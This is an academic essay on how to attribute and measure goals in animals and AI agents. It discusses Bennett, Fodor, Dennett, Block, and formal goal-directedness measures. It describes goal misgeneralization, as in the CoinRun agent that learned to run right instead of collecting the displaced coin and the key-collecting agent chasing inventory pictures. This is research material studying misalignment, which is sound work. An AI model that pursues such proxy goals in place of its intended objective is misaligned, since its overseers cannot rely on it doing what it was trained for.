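The test with flies and bark could distinguish between these two goals. If the frog also hunted flies by sound, for example, and never went after pellets in any other way, that would be evidence that it wanted flies. If snapping at small, dark, moving things is all it does, it is like the chameleon, and the unity condition gives us no reason to attribute either goal.

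If an animal's other behaviour is complex enough to justify talk of goals, Bennett allows several answers about what it wants. We could appeal to evolution or to what keeps the animal healthy, say that it wants something small and dark, or leave the question open. He thinks the choice matters little if we can identify mistakes elsewhere in its behaviour. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* sets a stricter standard, under which a theory has a problem if it permits several answers where science and common sense expect one.

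Some philosophers look to biological function for the answer, but they disagree about the frog. Ruth Millikan's answer is "frog food", because that is what had to be present for snapping to feed the frog's ancestors. Karen Neander's is "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to those features and can't detect whether an object is nutritious.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how an account of representation based on evolutionary history can conflict with behaviour. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those kimu enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things, which keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. But if someone plants a red flag among the predators, these kimu will eagerly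 go to it. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, what they detect still represents an absence of predators.

The CoinRun agent presents a similar conflict. Training rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and moving the coin played the same role as planting the flag in the kimu example. Bennett's approach starts from the agent's behaviour, so it favours "right" over "coin", just as it favours "red" for the kimu.

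### How finely we can specify a goal

For some pairs of goals, no choice of objects would show which one an agent has. Any flat, closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so an agent that wants figures with three angles will collect the same ones as an agent that wants figures with three sides. If something covered a corner, the agent's mistakes might show whether it recognizes the figures by counting corners or sides, but the same figures would still satisfy both goals.

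Fodor's other example is creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, which he assumes are always the same creatures in nature. This pair is easier to separate, because hearts and kidneys do different things. An experimenter could in principle build an artificial creature with only one of these organs and see whether the agent still responds to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard state the general problem as how to distinguish a goal that we describe with n propositions from one that we describe with n + 1. Most of their questions about a mouse that heads for cheese suggest a test:

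| Possible goals | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| This piece of cheese, or any piece | Replace the piece with another while the mouse watches |
| Cheese now, or cheese at any time | Offer cheese that it can claim now but eat only later |
| Cheese, or an end to hunger | Offer other food to a hungry mouse, and cheese to a full one |
| Cheese, or something yellow | Offer white cheese and a yellow block |
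| Cheese, or legal ownership of cheese | Nothing, if none of the mouse's behaviour depends on ownership |

Each test can separate one pair, but someone can always add another detail. If 20 details may each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If a mouse's choices depended on particular combinations, we might have to test them all.

Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, no hidden fact makes one of them correct. Many descriptions may remain possible, but the tests still rule out others.

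Bennett disagrees more clearly with Rajcic and Søgaard about whether a mouse that responds to yellow is searching for cheese. They argue that it can be, even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow, because its environment partly determines its goal. By Bennett's condition, if the same yellow patch sets off the behaviour every time, the inputs all belong to a single sensory kind, so the behaviour gives us no reason to say that the mouse wants cheese.

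### When one learned feature covers every case

A neural network can learn features much more abstract than the colour yellow. Suppose researchers find a feature in a maze agent that is active whenever food is reachable, however the maze looks, and that makes the agent set off. This single trigger would explain behaviour that had seemed to have many triggers. If the agent therefore fails the unity condition, we have less reason to say that it wants food as it gets better at recognizing when it can get food.

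Bennett says that inputs belong to the same sensory kind if they strike the animal as alike, however they strike us. For example, we may notice only that an animal reacts whenever another animal is frightened, when in fact it is reacting to a characteristic smell. If a network's internal features determine which inputs it treats as alike, his criterion seems to lead to the odd result that "reachable food" may also be a single sensory kind.

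Bennett requires a sensory kind to be describable by the intrinsic nature of the inputs. A smell qualifies because it is part of what reaches an animal's nose, but reachable food isn't part of an image in that way. The condition therefore has to describe the sensor inputs in a fixed vocabulary, as they are before the network processes them.

The number of triggers we need can depend heavily on the vocabulary we use to describe them. Suppose an agent is in one corner of a ten-by-ten grid and food is in the opposite corner. Each of the other squares is open or blocked, and the agent can't move diagonally. The shortest routes take nine steps across and nine up, in any order, so there are 18! / (9! × 9!) = 48,620 of them, and any one could be the only route open. If we can use the term "reachable food", one trigger covers every maze in which the agent can reach the food. If each trigger has to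 name particular squares that must be open or blocked, we need at least 48,620 triggers to cover the same mazes.

Fixing the vocabulary doesn't fully solve the problem. A short program can check whether a route exists by spreading out from the agent's square through open neighbouring squares, and that program is arguably a single mechanism that uses only facts about squares. If we applied the condition by counting the separate parts inside a system, an agent with one general-purpose planner might fail it while an agent with thousands of reflexes passed.

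Bennett's reply to Descartes suggests a better way to count mechanisms. Descartes thought that no machine could have enough separate organs to act well in all the situations that human reason can handle. Bennett answers that different mechanisms can share most of their physical parts. He counts rules of the form "in this kind of environment, perform this kind of action", and treats several as one only if they differ in nothing but the settings of a few adjustable quantities. By this count, a planner that handles thousands of differently arranged mazes meets his condition. He also suggests that thinking and wanting may require some overlap between the internal routes from input to output. A shared feature for reachable food could provide that overlap, so finding such a feature wouldn't count against attributing the goal.

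Applying Bennett's condition requires choosing a vocabulary for describing inputs. Even "buzzsaw" is abstract compared with pixels, because a buzzsaw can appear in many places against many backgrounds. But if we use a network's most abstract features, a single trigger may cover nearly any goal. A reasonable compromise is to describe inputs by simple objects and their positions, choosing these terms before running the tests and using them for every system we compare. The result still depends on that choice, much as Dennett's measure of compression depends on the language used.

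### CoinRun and the thermostat

The CoinRun agent probably falls in Bennett's middle range when its behaviour is described in terms of objects and positions. It deals with saws, enemies and walls, which is more variety than a thermostat faces. But a few rules might cover most of what it does, such as going right and jumping when a hazard is close, with adjustments for distance. A script by Armstrong and colleagues that only moved and jumped to the right got the displaced coin almost as often as the agent did.

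A stronger test would be a level where the agent has to go left before it can get further right. An agent that only has a habit of going right should get stuck, while one that has the goal of getting as far right as it can, and can see the route, should go left first.

Training a neural network to control a heater doesn't by itself give the controller a goal. A network that reads one thermometer and turns one heater on and off may have millions of weights and still follow the same rule as a thermostat. Changing its target from 68 to 72 degrees would change only one setting.

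Suppose we give a thermostat a weather forecast and control of the blinds and windows, and let it message the owner. It might open the blinds on a sunny winter morning, close the windows before a storm, and ask the owner to shut a door. No single sensor reading prompts all these actions, and each new method strengthens the case for saying it wants to keep the room at 68 degrees. Bennett says explicitly that the condition doesn't depend on whether the system is an animal or an artefact.

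Bennett later realized that satisfying the condition isn't enough for prediction. In his example, Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, these are exactly the cities he knows whose local government uses a ward system. The coincidence gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he encounters. It could also be a coincidence that an animal's various behaviours all get it food. We can predict new ways of getting food only if the animal has its existing behaviours because they get food, whether through evolution or through learning from experience. If so, seeing it run and climb for food gives us some reason to expect it to dig for food too.

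Reinforcement learning gives us a reason of this kind, because it strengthens responses that lead to reward. But researchers tested the CoinRun agent without further training, so it couldn't learn from what happened when the coin moved. Bennett imagined animals with many useful responses and no ability to change them, and expected them to do well until their surroundings changed. In CoinRun, training strengthened moves to the right because they led to the coin. This gives us reason to expect the agent to keep going right on new levels like those in training, but much less reason to expect it to find a way past a hazard it has never met.

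## Testing whether a goal predicts better than a rival model

We can use Bennett's condition to decide when a goal is a reasonable description of an agent, but not to measure how well the goal predicts. For that, we have to compare it with another model of the same behaviour. Researchers have proposed several formal tests that use different rival models. Some compare the goal with random choice and others with a table of responses, so a goal can do well in one test and badly in another.

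### Every behaviour fits some goal

A common way to make a goal precise is to write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. According to coherence arguments, an agent that acts in any other way wastes things it values. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The assistant ends up paying $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original one.

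Some people infer that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, because capable systems will avoid this kind of waste. Rohin Shah objected that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace restates the objection using a creature that only twitches on the ground. If the creature's policy is π, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

where h is everything that has happened so far. The creature maximizes U perfectly. We can write a similar function for the assistant, which may have wanted to make exactly those purchases in that order. Knowing only that a system maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't rule out anything it might do.

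Grace replies that coherence could make a behaviour much less likely without making it impossible, and that coherence depends on what an agent prefers as well as on what it does. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave alike for now, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple settles the argument. Similarly, if the assistant prefers having money and has no special fondness for that series of purchases, it has a reason to change its behaviour. Grace expects such changes to make systems better at bringing about particular outcomes.

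The second reply assumes that preferences exist apart from behaviour, which goal reductionists would dispute. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has no preferences beyond its tendencies to act. Grace also notes that hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure have not made humans coherent. The argument gives some reason to expect goals in advanced AI, but no way to check whether a particular system has goals.

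U is a poor theory of the creature because we can't work out U's value in a new situation until we know what the creature does there. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a definition that excludes such functions, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as maximizing something. To predict the twitching, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and then applied U would be longer and no more accurate.

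Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues a goal, so having such a model of a system doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Another commenter objected that to apply the definition, we have to work out what the system does and compare this with what many different maximizers would do, and by then we could just look for the behaviour that worries us.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives more weight to behavior in new situations. Suppose two programs make the same moves in tic-tac-toe, but one reads the rules and searches ahead while the other looks up each move in a stored table. If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone. We could say that the second program has the goal of following its table. Shah doesn't want to count such goals, but admits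 to having no theory that separates them from ordinary ones.

### Separating the goal from the planning

Even an ordinary goal predicts nothing until we assume something about how well the agent pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what happens when we try to learn both the goal and how the agent pursues it from behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function R and the agent's way of pursuing it, including all its biases and mistakes, as a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy.

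For any policy and any reward function, we can choose a planner that produces that policy from that reward. For example, the CoinRun agent's button presses could come from a goal of going right and good planning, from a goal of getting coins and a bias that makes the agent run past them, or even from a goal of going left and a planner that always chooses the worst action for that goal.

We might hope that the sensible pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and argue that three contrived pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

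- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

The first pair is a description of the responses plus a goal that has no effect on them, and the second is built in much the same way as U. Any pair that fits can produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. A few lines of code can build each contrived pair from π, so both are close to the minimum complexity. A few lines can also reverse the signs of a sensible planner and its reward, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that seeks coins competently from one that wants to avoid coins and plans perversely.

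They conjecture that the sensible pair for a human is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much the last digits of your social security number affect what you will pay for something, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. For a simple maze agent, the difference in complexity could be very small, because the shortest program for its policy may already consist of a goal and a method for finding routes.

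Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. All the planner-reward pairs that fit it then predict the same actions, so choosing the wrong pair causes mistakes only when we use the reward for something other than predicting the agent, such as helping someone get what they want. If we have seen only part of the behaviour, however, pairs that fit it equally well can predict different actions in new situations, so we have to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and hold that observation alone can't supply them. The tests below assume that an agent with a goal tends to choose the actions that serve that goal best. This may be false of a particular agent, but it makes the goal's predictions definite enough to be shown wrong.

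### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a test that compares a goal with a rival model, a table of responses. A system is treated as an agent when it is described by a goal, and as a device when it is described by a rule from inputs to outputs. Any system can be described either way, so the test compares how probable each description makes the observed actions.

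In the experiments, an object moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and the best steps are those on a shortest route to the goal. In the model, the object takes a best step with some fixed probability. The model averages over all values of that probability, so it can also describe a clumsy agent.

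The device model is a table with 24 contexts, one for each combination of the object's last move and what is directly in front of it. The four moves and six kinds of square (wall, empty or one of the balloons) allow more than 280 trillion different tables. The model learns the entries as the object moves. If the object has been in a context N times and made a certain move on n of those occasions, the model gives that move a probability of

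(n + 1) / (N + 4)

the next time. This is 1/4 in a new context and 2/5 after the object has made the move there once. After nine visits with the same move each time, it is 10/13, or about 0.77.

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual moves gives the probability of a whole path under each model. If we consider agents and devices equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

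The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, in nats. Lower numbers are better, and a number one nat lower means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the object did | Device | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | −19.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.5 |
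| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | −2.5 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. For the circling object, the device model predicted better because a few entries cover everything it does. If the circle involves four contexts, the object visits each about six times, and the formula gives a total of about 18 nats, close to the reported figure.

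The device model also did much better than the goal-based model when the object followed the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the object's path better than the assumption that it wants to avoid walls.

For the random path, the test gives a 92% probability that the object is a device. But both models predict the path worse than assigning each move a probability of 1/4, which gives 138.6 nats. The 92% means only that the device model predicted the path better than the other model, not that it predicted it well.

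A system can count as an agent in this test even if it only reacts to its current input. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

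### What the device model can contain

This comparison is the relevant one for goal attribution, because it tests whether the goal predicts better than a list of learned responses. But the result depends on which responses the list can include. In these experiments, the table recorded only the square in front of the object, so the position of a distant balloon couldn't be a trigger.

Suppose the table instead had an entry for every square of the grid, and the object repeatedly walked the same ten-step route to a balloon. The table would give each step a probability of 1/4 on the first run, 11/14 (about 0.79) after ten runs, and about 0.97 after a hundred. The goal would predict nearly all the steps from early on, so it would gain most of its lead before the table filled in. To keep distinguishing the two, we would have to start the object somewhere new, where the table is still empty but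 the goal implies a route.

The choice of agent models matters as much. In another experiment, the object set off towards one balloon and then turned towards the green one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent model to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, it beat the device model by 34 nats. Without switching, it lost by 28 nats. The same path was therefore overwhelming evidence for either an agent or a device, depending on whether the agent model allowed the goal to change.

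Unequal starting odds are less of a problem than a missing kind of response or goal, because more evidence can overcome any such odds but can't add what the models leave out. Someone who thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would still be undecided after the direct run to the magenta balloon, and would need more evidence to decide.

The device model could include every possible program, with a prior probability of 2^−ℓ for a program of length ℓ bits. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the planner's length in extra bits. That limits the agent model's lead, however much behaviour is observed. If the planner takes 5,000 bits, as in the earlier example of the maze agents, the lead can't exceed about 5,000 bits. If the device model wins, the winning program may be one that plans.

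Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs, which would make devices that plan less probable. But this penalty doesn't count the agent model's own planning, so it may make everything look like an agent. One possible correction they suggest is to give a goal of length ℓ a prior of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which doubles the penalty on the goal's length. The observed behaviour doesn't determine how large this correction should be.

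### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used this test to define the failure they had demonstrated in CoinRun. To separate it from a loss of competence, they compare two probabilities for the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of situations it passes through and actions it takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first adds up the trajectory's probability under every possible objective R, weighted by the prior η_agt(R). The second does the same for every device d, where a device is simply a policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy gets low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there,

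p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

We can then infer which objective R the policy appears to pursue, because the probability of R given the trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

One test of the definition used a small maze where any open square could be the goal. One trajectory came from a policy that reached the goal in the ordinary maze. The other three represented ways such a policy might behave after a change, by going to the goal's old position, getting lost when started from a new place, or finding the goal from anywhere. The first two numeric columns are again in nats.

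| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the ordinary maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal from anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition gives the intended classification for all four policies. The policy that goes to the old position counts as an agent and gets low reward, so it shows goal misgeneralization. The policy that gets lost has memorized a route and moves randomly elsewhere, so its low reward comes from incompetence.

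Langosco and colleagues did this calculation only for the small maze. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the choice of devices could also change the answer. If the prior gives enough weight to scripts that only move and jump to the right, p_dev(τ) could exceed p_agt(τ), and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would no longer satisfy the definition, even though the agent would still run past the coin in the same way.

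Another of their experiments shows why it matters to compare a goal with a rival model. An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This fits a goal of collecting keys. But sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it already had. A trigger such as "approach key shapes" predicts this mistake, while a goal of collecting keys predicts it only if we add that the agent can't tell a key from a picture of one.

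### Scoring a goal against random choice

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that doesn't require a list of devices. It measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random choice does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness because their prediction from the goal is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. This assumes nothing about the agent except its average utility.

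For a single decision, that policy makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. The number β represents how reliably the agent chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best action. For a decision between n actions, the score is

max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

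where π_β(action) is the predicted probability of the action that the agent actually took. For a series of decisions, the score adds up these differences.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction sets β to ln 3, since

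e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 3 / (3 + 1/3) = 0.9

The average log-probability is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the score is −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368 nats.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest score for the goal of getting cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident, and mention that the score could be given a negative sign in such cases. The planner with reversed signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument works the same way.

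A score of 0.37 nats equals 0.53 bits. We would save the same amount per choice by stating the goal and its exceptions instead of listing every move, if we ignore the bits needed to state the goal. So this score has the same limitation as a comparison with the bit map. A list with two entries, "if the cheese is on the left, go left" and "if the cheese is on the right, go right", each correct 90% of the time, would also beat random choice by 0.37 nats, so the goal predicts the mouse no better than the list does. A thermostat that always switches its heater the right way would score 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum for two actions.

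We could use the same calculation to compare the goal with the list by fitting both to some situations and testing them in others. Suppose the list had no relevant entry for the new situations and gave each action a probability of 0.5, while the mouse still went to the cheese 90% of the time. The goal would then score 0.37 nats per choice higher than the list. The score for the original mouse provides no evidence that the goal predicts better than the list.

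### Goals that are easy to satisfy

MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach the top right corner without being blown off a cliff along the top row. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four squares along each edge, and computed the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, even though each policy was optimal, because success is weaker evidence of aiming at the target when more policies succeed.

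They also ran a version that searches for whichever utility function best predicts the policy. Its scores stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest target squares. A goal of reaching only those squares predicted this behavior well, so the highest-scoring goal was narrower than the one the policy was optimal for.

The triviality objection returns if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions. Any policy that never acts at random then gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on other things, such as the state of the environment. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would reveal little. But the score may be misleadingly low if we leave out what an agent really aims at, so they interpret a low score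 as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

The score also covers only the situations an agent actually encounters, so on ordinary CoinRun levels it can't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances might separate true goals from those that happen to predict well. *Discovering Agents* uses such changes to test whether something is an agent at all. An agent would adapt if its actions came to have different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

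### Policies that optimization tends to produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, leave the particular goal open. They ask whether a policy looks like the kind that results from pursuing some goal or other. In one version of their measure, the score is

G(π) = P(π | optimized for a random reward) / P(π | drawn at random)

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. A random draw produces any given policy about once in a million tries. If optimizing for random rewards produces a particular policy once in 100,000 tries, that policy's score is about 10.

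In practice, a trained classifier estimates which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common in its training data and it gives a probability of 0.9 that the policy came from optimization, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In tests on thousands of small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed where it was. Optimized policies did this less and tended to keep more states within reach. The rival is again a random policy, so a high score doesn't show that a goal predicts better than a list of responses, since an optimized policy could itself be stored as a list.

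Another version compares policies optimized for rewards in only a few states with policies optimized for rewards in many, instead of with random policies. Getting a rare reward requires looking further ahead. Xu and Rivera tried to apply this comparison to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, giving feedback on either one randomly chosen token (a piece of text the model processes) or all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds of training apart on a different set of problems, with some noise. This shows that the amount of feedback makes a detectable difference to a model's internal activity, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, since a model that gets feedback on one token per answer needn't be aiming at anything further ahead.

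### Whether the measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and some of their objections concern special cases. If a mouse is in a grid without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering is as good as the best strategy. The same is true if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. They worry that the mouse would then count as pursuing any outcome it can't affect.

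MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in both cases, because a utility function that the mouse can't affect predicts its behaviour no better than random choice does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese, but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. We should expect this if the score measures evidence of a goal, since someone locked in an empty room may want cheese badly but can't do anything with regard to cheese that would show it.

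Their example with two mice is harder to answer. If the mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A test that treats the other mouse as a fixed part of the environment could count a successful bluff as a mistake. Methods from game theory can represent this reasoning, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

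The more general objection is that every measure depends on the observer's choices, including how finely to specify the goal. Schaul, Singh and their co-authors (2025) argue similarly, from reinforcement learning, that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues had already described their own definition as relative and their result as a subjective probability.

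A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Likewise, once we fix the goal, the rival model, the assumptions about planning and the situations to test, anyone can check which model gives the agent's actions a higher probability. If we fix them before seeing the results, nobody can rescue a goal by inventing a new utility function afterwards. But this test can't give us a single amount of goal-directedness that belongs to the system whatever we compare it with.

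Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a modest version of this reply, that such measures are useful tools despite their theoretical problems. They ask researchers to state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where appropriate. For the mouse that takes the cheese 90% of the time, a proper report would say that the goal predicts its choices better than random choice does, by 0.37 nats per decision, but no better than a list with two entries.

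## Whether one internal state must lie behind a goal

Two agents that always act alike get the same score if they are scored on their actions. But one may work out its route to the top right corner, while the other follows thousands of unrelated rules that happen to lead there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought a goal was real only if some structure inside the system represented it. Dennett thought a goal could be real without any such structure. They were arguing about human beliefs and desires, but researchers can now test a version of the question on neural networks by changing what happens inside them.

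### Fodor's inner structure and Dennett's small causes

In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) summarizes Fodor's position as the claim that someone has a belief or desire if and only if they stand in a certain relation to a representation in their mind. Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in an inner language. On his view, to want something is to have the right sentence in a "desire box", which is much like having a goal slot. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

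Dennett's counterexample is a chess program that, according to a programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicts the program's play, but no part of the program corresponds to it, because nothing in the program is about queens or about doing anything early. The philosopher Robert Cummins suggested how this could happen. A program could be set to favor moving its less valuable pieces and also to favor aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the queen tends to come out.

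Fodor replied that such cases are derivative. People once called many liquids water, and chemists then found that H₂O accounts for what water does, so pure H₂O became the core case. Similarly, Fodor thought that explanations in terms of desires work because an inner state usually represents the desired outcome and causes the behaviour. Where no such state exists, in his view, we can still talk of a desire, but doing so explains nothing.

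Dennett proposed another explanation for why such talk works. He quoted the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that an account of someone's practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". She thought it usually absurd to treat the account as a record of actual mental processes. Dennett added that the order could come from very many small causes, none of which has the form of the whole. Evolution and learning can favour arrangements that follow a good rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics.

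Dennett illustrated this with a second set of dot pictures. The program behind the original frames drew perfect bars and then added noise, which is how Fodor thinks the mind works. The new program scattered black dots around five positions along each row, most densely at the centres. It then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step in the program drew one. The second program sometimes puts an edge slightly out of place, so a close look can reveal which program made a picture. Dennett argued that it can be reasonable to ignore this difference and describe both pictures as bars.

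Dennett claimed only that Fodor's view went further than the evidence, not that he had shown it to be wrong. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, even recommends Fodor's view as a first hypothesis. Geneticists learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units realized in stretches of DNA, and later found that the molecular details didn't quite match. Looking for a goal inside a system could be useful in the same way, even if what we find isn't much like a desire.

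### A list of every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that raises the question of inner workings. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence from that conversation. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

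Block's machine replies sensibly to anything by looking up a stored reply, yet he says it has the intelligence of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He requires only that the process have a certain richness, which looking up a reply lacks. The process need not resemble ours, so he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently.

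The list would be enormous. Block uses an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores one reply to each sentence the judge might type at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this machine still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

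Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett responded to an early version of the argument by adding a condition to the definition, so that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the computation required. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the new condition concerns the process inside the machine. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence.

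Block's question about intelligence can also be asked about goals. A large enough lookup table could reproduce every move of an agent that heads for the top right corner. Fodor would have to say that the table doesn't want to reach the corner, because no entry represents that outcome. Dennett can accept that the table's moves contain the same pattern as the agent's, and add that we will never meet anything that produces the pattern from a table.

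Trained networks support Dennett on this last point. A complete table for CoinRun would need an entry for every possible image. The network has far too few weights to store one, so it must reuse the same weights for a vast number of images. But this doesn't show that the network represents a goal. The parts it reuses could be detectors for buzzsaws and walls, each with its own effect on which button the network presses.

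### Changing one state and watching many behaviours

Block's table suggests a way to test whether one internal state lies behind a goal. Changing one entry in the table changes the machine's reply at one point in one conversation, and nothing else. But if an agent's moves in many places all depend on one state that represents its destination, changing that state should redirect all of them. The agent should then head for the new destination from each place, turning left in one and right in another as the route requires.

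Psychologists have long tested for goals in a similar way, by observing behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes experiments in which a previously rewarding outcome stops being rewarding, for example because the water in a maze has moved. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal, whereas continuing to go there looks like habit. They reason that a goal should combine with new knowledge to change what the animal does.

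Researchers can keep a network's input fixed and change its activations, the numbers its units produce in response to that input. An edit that only makes the agent worse at its task is weak evidence that those activations lie behind its goal, because damage to almost any important part of the network would do that. The agent has to head competently for the outcome the edit was meant to produce. Researchers also need to compare the edit with others of similar size, in case any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

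This tests for an intervening variable, such as thirst in rats. Sober's point about common causes still applies, so finding such a state doesn't show whether it represents a goal or something else.

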